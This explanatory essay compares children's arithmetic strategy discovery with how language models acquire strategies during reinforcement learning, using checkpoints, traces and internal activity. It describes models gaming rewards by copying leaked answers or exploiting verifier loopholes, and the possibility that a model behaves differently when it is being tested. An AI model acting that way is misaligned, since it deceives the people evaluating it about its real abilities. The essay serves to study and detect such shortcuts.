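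Psychologists have a related problem in many decision experiments, where people uncover one piece of information at a time so that the researcher can see what they look at. Glöckner notes that this makes it harder for people to use quick, intuitive strategies. The records may be accurate, but they describe how people decide when they have to look things up one by one.

By studying attempts from training or ordinary use, researchers can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They can code those traces and cut them short afterward without affecting the original answers. A diagnostic problem is harder to disguise because it requires changing the prompt. If the measures that leave the prompt unchanged suggest much more copying in ordinary use than in tests, the model may be treating the tests differently.

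### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third demonstration of each puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or removing objects, produced more similar activity than two puzzles that required different ones. In the layer where the effect was strongest, this happened in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

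So the model had information about the required operation before it wrote anything. This doesn't show which rule it used, because the intended rule in the earlier example and Gemini's unintended one both remove two shapes and differ only in how they select them. Internal activity in the same layer was much less informative about selection, at 58%. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that the correlation they found does not establish that the model relies on this information to produce its answers.

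To establish that, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes. In the multiplication example, they could record the activity that a problem number of 735 produces and insert it while the model reads a prompt with the problem number 775. If the model then answers 735, it is using the problem number. If it answers 765 whichever number they insert, it is probably calculating. This test could help separate copying from silent calculation, which the early-answer score and the trace do poorly.

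Internal evidence can also share the weaknesses of other measures. Researchers often train a classifier to recognize shortcuts from internal activity, using examples labeled with cue removal or a coded trace. Systematic mistakes in those labels can carry over to the classifier, so its agreement with the original measure would not be independent support. Access is also limited, since outside researchers can examine the internal activity of open models such as Qwen3.5-27B, but only the developer can do so for most commercial models.

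## Following strategies through training

Classifying a finished model's answers shows which strategies it uses, but not when it learned them or what they replaced. Similarly, when psychologists compared children of different ages, they learned that older children added differently, but not how the change came about. To find that out, a researcher has to observe a learner while the change is happening.

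Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The microgenetic method*, describe a way to do this. It has three requirements:

- Observe each child throughout the period of change.
- Observe often, relative to how fast the child is changing.
- Analyze each trial closely enough to infer the process behind it.

Such studies take a lot of time and effort, but they can catch strategies that children use only briefly. In Siegler and Stern's study, for example, the stage when children canceled without saying so usually lasted only a few trials. An experimenter who looked only at every tenth problem would often have missed it.

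### How children discovered the min strategy

Siegler and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student, used the method to study how children discover the min strategy. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it and gave them seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. After each problem, they asked the child how he or she had solved it. From these reports and the video recordings, they could identify the exact trial on which a child first used the strategy.

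Seven of the nine children discovered the min strategy, some within the first five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. The biggest change came when the experimenters introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23. Solving 24 + 3 takes 27 counts when starting from one, but three with the min strategy. Siegler reports that the strategy's share of the trials that involved counting rose from 15% to 65% within two sessions. The children kept using it when the experimenters went back to problems such as 7 + 4.

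The percentages are rough because there were only nine children, but ordinary practice is unlikely to explain so large a change in two sessions. Daily testing might also produce an artificial kind of learning, although according to Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method*, the changes seem comparable to those in longer studies, apart from taking less time.

### Overlapping waves

Siegler proposed that children's strategies develop like overlapping waves. A child knows several strategies at any time, and how often the child uses each one rises and falls. The child may start using a strategy long before it becomes the most common one, and may keep using it long after another has overtaken it. Psychologists had previously described development as a staircase, on which a child used one strategy and then moved up to a better one.

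Siegler's computer model of strategy choice shows how such waves could arise. Each time the model uses a strategy, it records the strategy's speed and accuracy, both on that problem and in general. These records determine the strategy's strength, and the probability of choosing it is

P(strategy) = its strength ÷ total strength of all the strategies

When a problem is new to the model, the choice of strategy depends only on each strategy's general record. A new strategy has no record, so it receives temporary "novelty points", which fade as the model uses it more.

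The model also links each problem to every answer it gives, right or wrong. Accurate counting gradually builds a strong link to the right answer, and recall, which is faster, then replaces counting. The model can also recover from early errors. In a version for multiplication, it got 8 × 9 wrong on 8 of its first 10 attempts but was right 99% of the time by the end, because its slower strategies produced 72 more often than any other answer.

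### How an outcome reward differs

Outcome rewards also make successful strategies more common. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on arithmetic and mathematics problems. After training, the models used the most successful kinds of reasoning more often, though the success rate of each kind sometimes hardly changed. They measured those rates by giving a model the beginning of a solution of each kind and letting it finish, much as a no-choice condition makes a person use a particular strategy.

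If each strategy's success rate is fixed, they show that ideal training would end with

new share ∝ old share × exp(success rate ÷ β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example, a model multiplied on half of its attempts, with 70% success, and copied a leaked answer on the other half, with 100% success. With β at 0.1, copying would end up with 95% of attempts. With β at 0.001, which Chen, Li and Zou describe as typical, it would end up with practically all of them. Under Siegler's rule, if strength were simply accuracy, copying would get 1.0 ÷ 1.7, or 59%. So his rule keeps weaker strategies in use, while outcome training tends to pick a single winner.

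Siegler's model also differs from outcome-reward training in what it rewards. It favors the faster of two equally accurate strategies, whereas a plain outcome reward treats them the same unless the slower one runs out of tokens. A child who counts from one to solve 24 + 3 still gets the right answer, so an outcome reward alone would give the child no reason to stop. Outcome rewards have no equivalent of novelty points either, and a strategy that never appears in an attempt can't be rewarded. They also depend on what the verifier accepts rather than on real accuracy, which Siegler's model tracks.

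Even the best strategy can take a long time to win. In the simplest version of the theory, the push toward a strategy is

push = share × (its success rate − average success rate)

In one of Chen, Li and Zou's examples, the best strategy starts with 5% of attempts, the second-best with 70%, and the others with a combined 25%. Suppose their success rates are 90%, 80% and 10%. The average is 63%, so the push is 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.014, for the best strategy and 0.70 × 0.17, or about 0.12, for the second-best. Training at first strengthens the second-best strategy almost nine times as much. A researcher who stopped watching then might wrongly conclude that the model had settled on it. A researcher could likewise miss a rare shortcut that earns more reward than the intended method.

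### Applying the method to checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can give every checkpoint the same diagnostic problems, sample many answers to each, classify each answer with the combined measures, and plot each strategy's share of the answers across checkpoints. Unlike a child, who learns something from each session, a checkpoint isn't changed by testing, so the researcher can go back and test any stage of training again.

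Suppose a model trains on multiplication problems with leaked answers. Throughout training, it gets 70% of problems right when it multiplies, but it copies the leaked answer more and more often. A researcher also gives each checkpoint prompts in which the leaked number is false.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that copy | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Rewarded attempts in training | 70% | 76% | 85% | 94% |
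| Right answers with a false number | 70% | 56% | 35% | 14% |

The rewards alone would look the same if the model were getting better at multiplying, but the shares show that it isn't. The growing gap between original and renamed trains in Helff and colleagues' experiment also showed that models were using a shortcut, as did the rising TRACE scores in models with a loophole.

However, a share averaged over all problems can mislead. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen2.5 model to solve arithmetic problems written in invented symbols by working either forward from the starting number or backward from the result. Working forward suited problems that asked for the result, and working backward suited those that asked for the starting number. At first, the model picked a method at random. The researchers then trained it with an outcome reward,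 saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, and classified its solutions.

The model quickly learned to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on both types of problem. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the share of forward reasoning rose to about 90%. The model still used backward reasoning where it worked better, but a single plot of the overall shares could make it look as if forward reasoning was replacing it. Researchers should therefore plot the shares separately for each type of problem, just as they had to compare 9 + 1 with 5 + 5 to understand children's choices.

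### New strategies under an outcome reward

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) comes closest to repeating Siegler and Jenkins's study with a model. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, one rule at a time. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reduce long strings to a single target letter. The reward depended only on the layout of the steps and the final letter, but the researchers could check every step against the rules.

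Many of the problems were too long for the model to keep applying one rule at a time within the 256-token limit. It could save tokens by combining consecutive rules, such as by turning "bae" directly into "a", or by applying several independent rules at once. Both methods are valid on any string where the rules apply.

At first, successful solutions consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Steps that combined successive rules became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Steps that applied independent rules at the same time spread later. New combinations appeared throughout training, but by the end most combined steps were ones the model had used before. Different kinds of steps coexisted for thousands of iterations, as Siegler's account would predict.

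The model also took relatively few invalid steps, even though solutions containing them could still earn the reward. A second model, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, took many more. Imitation reinforces every step in a successful solution, including invalid ones. GRPO also trains on failed attempts, so it discourages a step that is more common in failed attempts at a problem than in successful ones.

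This is encouraging, but it depends on invalid steps usually leading to failure. A reliable loophole would have the opposite effect. The paper's main text says the model saw only the starting string, but an appendix says it also saw the target letter. The discrepancy matters because a model could jump straight to a target it had seen. Otherwise it would have had to guess among as many as 20 letters, so cheating would have worked much less often.

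The researchers found similar results when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, and every success used at least one valid combined step. The starting model rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a simplification that training had never required and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases, so it had learned more than a list of particular strings.

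Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, saw no new strategies. A model that had learned only forward reasoning never discovered backward reasoning and leveled off at about 60% accuracy. The experiments differ in many ways, including training length. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps, while Abdulsalam and colleagues saw combined steps spread only after several thousand. Similarly, two of the nine children Siegler and Jenkins studied had not found the min strategy after 30 sessions, but they might have found it later.

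### How traces change as skill grows

*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) tracked several models as they learned to answer programming, mathematics and commonsense questions. Reasoning traces grew longer as accuracy improved, then shortened while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did about as well with their reasoning switched off. The researchers compare this to a person who masters a skill and no longer has to think about it.

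The shrinking of a model's traces resembles children's move from counting to recall, but it could also mean that the model has learned a shortcut. Many of the questions were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. Models trained on one set of questions got worse at the other two as their traces shrank, but this may be because they forgot unrelated skills. New questions of the kind they were trained on would be a better test of whether their strategies were robust.

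The share of traces that the researchers counted as correct fell while accuracy rose. The fall could reflect sound traces that skipped an easy step, since a trace had to include every step to count as correct. The timing of the peak is also uncertain. The researchers report 100 training iterations and a measurement every 50 steps. If a step is an iteration, they measured each model only three times, which is too few to locate a peak.

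People often look for sudden discoveries in the traces. Guo and colleagues highlighted an "aha moment" in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote "wait" and reconsidered its approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such moments help. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. For the smallest model, they sampled eight answers to every problem at each of 20 checkpoints, under four randomness settings. They then used a language model to look for changes of approach in over a million traces.

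Such changes appeared in 6.3% of traces. Of these traces, 6.6% reached the right answer, compared with 29% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because many of the changes occurred on sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% when it didn't. The difference shrank to about 8 percentage points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, so much of the gap arose because models changed approach more often on harder problems.

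They found no stage of training at which changes of approach reliably helped. This is good evidence that writing "wait" is not a sign of insight, but weaker evidence about how strategies develop. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so there may have been little development to observe. A change of approach within a trace is also different from a change in a model's strategies over training. Children could discover the min strategy without noticing they had done anything new, and a model could likewise adopt a new strategy without writing "wait".

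### Does training narrow the range of strategies?

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model imitates another model's traces. The researchers sampled 256 solutions to each competition problem and grouped similar ones. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

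| Training | AIME 2024, correct / incorrect | AMC 2023, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 / 88.2 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 / 46.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| Imitation | 22.2 / 82.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 / 22.6 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

Imitation added many correct solutions but kept most of the incorrect ones on the harder test. Reinforcement learning removed incorrect solutions and usually some correct ones too. These numbers are only a rough guide to strategies. The researchers grouped solutions by shared sequences of characters, so one strategy worded two ways could be counted twice. A model with more right answers also has more chances to produce different ones. In addition, the researchers compared finished models from several developers rather than checkpoints from a single training run.

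Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, avoided some of these problems. They used a language model to group solutions by their main idea, and compared equal numbers of solutions from a Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach missing from the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 solutions from before training compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 from after training used a much faster search.

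Reinforcement learning may have created some of these strategies, but others may have been too rare to show up before. If a model uses a strategy on 1% of attempts, 16 samples will miss it 85% of the time, and 256 samples will miss it 8% of the time. A researcher needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Gaps in the record

Checkpoints can be too far apart to show a change. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) studies how a language model learns grammar and meaning. The earliest public checkpoint came from step 20,000, when performance on many of the paper's tasks had already stabilized, so the paper used a newly trained series with more checkpoints from the early steps.

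Repeating a training run doesn't always reproduce the timing of a change. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a brief early change in the Pythia language models. It occurred at step 2,000 in a released 160-million-parameter model, but at step 2,850 in a new model with the same design and more frequent checkpoints. A developer would do better to save checkpoints often during the original run, test a few of them, and then test more wherever the shares have changed.

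As d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro note, developers of reasoning models rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training. For most commercial models, then, only the developer can study how strategies changed. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having published 267 checkpoints for one of its models, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). But these come from the earlier stages of training, before developers adapt a model to particular uses. For the instruction-following version of OLMo 2, another of the institute's models, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists only seven checkpoints, including the final one.

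### Strategies that fade or return

A model can lose a strategy while its training accuracy stays high. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small network to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labeled characters and asked for the label of a third, which always matched one of the two. The network could either find the matching character and copy its label, or remember the third character's label from training and choose it from the two shown.

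Copying a label from the prompt and recalling it from memory both give the right answer in training, so the researchers swapped the two labels to tell the strategies apart. A network that copies from the prompt will give the swapped label, while one that relies on memory will give the old one. Copying appeared first and came to dominate. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training examples, after which the network relied mainly on memory. It lost its ability to use new labels, so further training had replaced a more general strategy with a narrower one. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, and the network was tiny, but it shows why a robust strategy at one checkpoint may be gone at a later one.

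The strategies also shared parts of the network. During the switch, the second layer stayed almost the same and the first layer accounted for most of the change. The researchers found that the slower development of the memory strategy had helped copying emerge. Two strategies can therefore compete to produce the same answers while relying on some of the same parts of the network.

Rare strategies can also come back. *SAGE* (2026) searched correct mathematics solutions for keywords that suggest proof by contradiction. These proofs remained extremely rare under ordinary GRPO but became much more common when the researchers changed how the model explored solutions. A shortcut that seems to have disappeared could also return if a later stage of training contains the cue or faulty verifier that once earned it reward.

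A rare shortcut is much more likely to appear during training than in a test. Cheng and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems in every training step, or about 1.6 million attempts over 200 steps. A shortcut used on one attempt in 10,000 would appear about 160 times in such a run. A researcher who sampled 16 answers to each of 100 problems would have an 85% chance of missing it.

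A developer could look for a dormant shortcut by restoring the loophole and briefly training a copy of the model. If the shortcut spreads much faster in the copy than in a comparison model that never learned it, the original model probably retained some of what it had learned, even if the shortcut no longer appeared in its answers.
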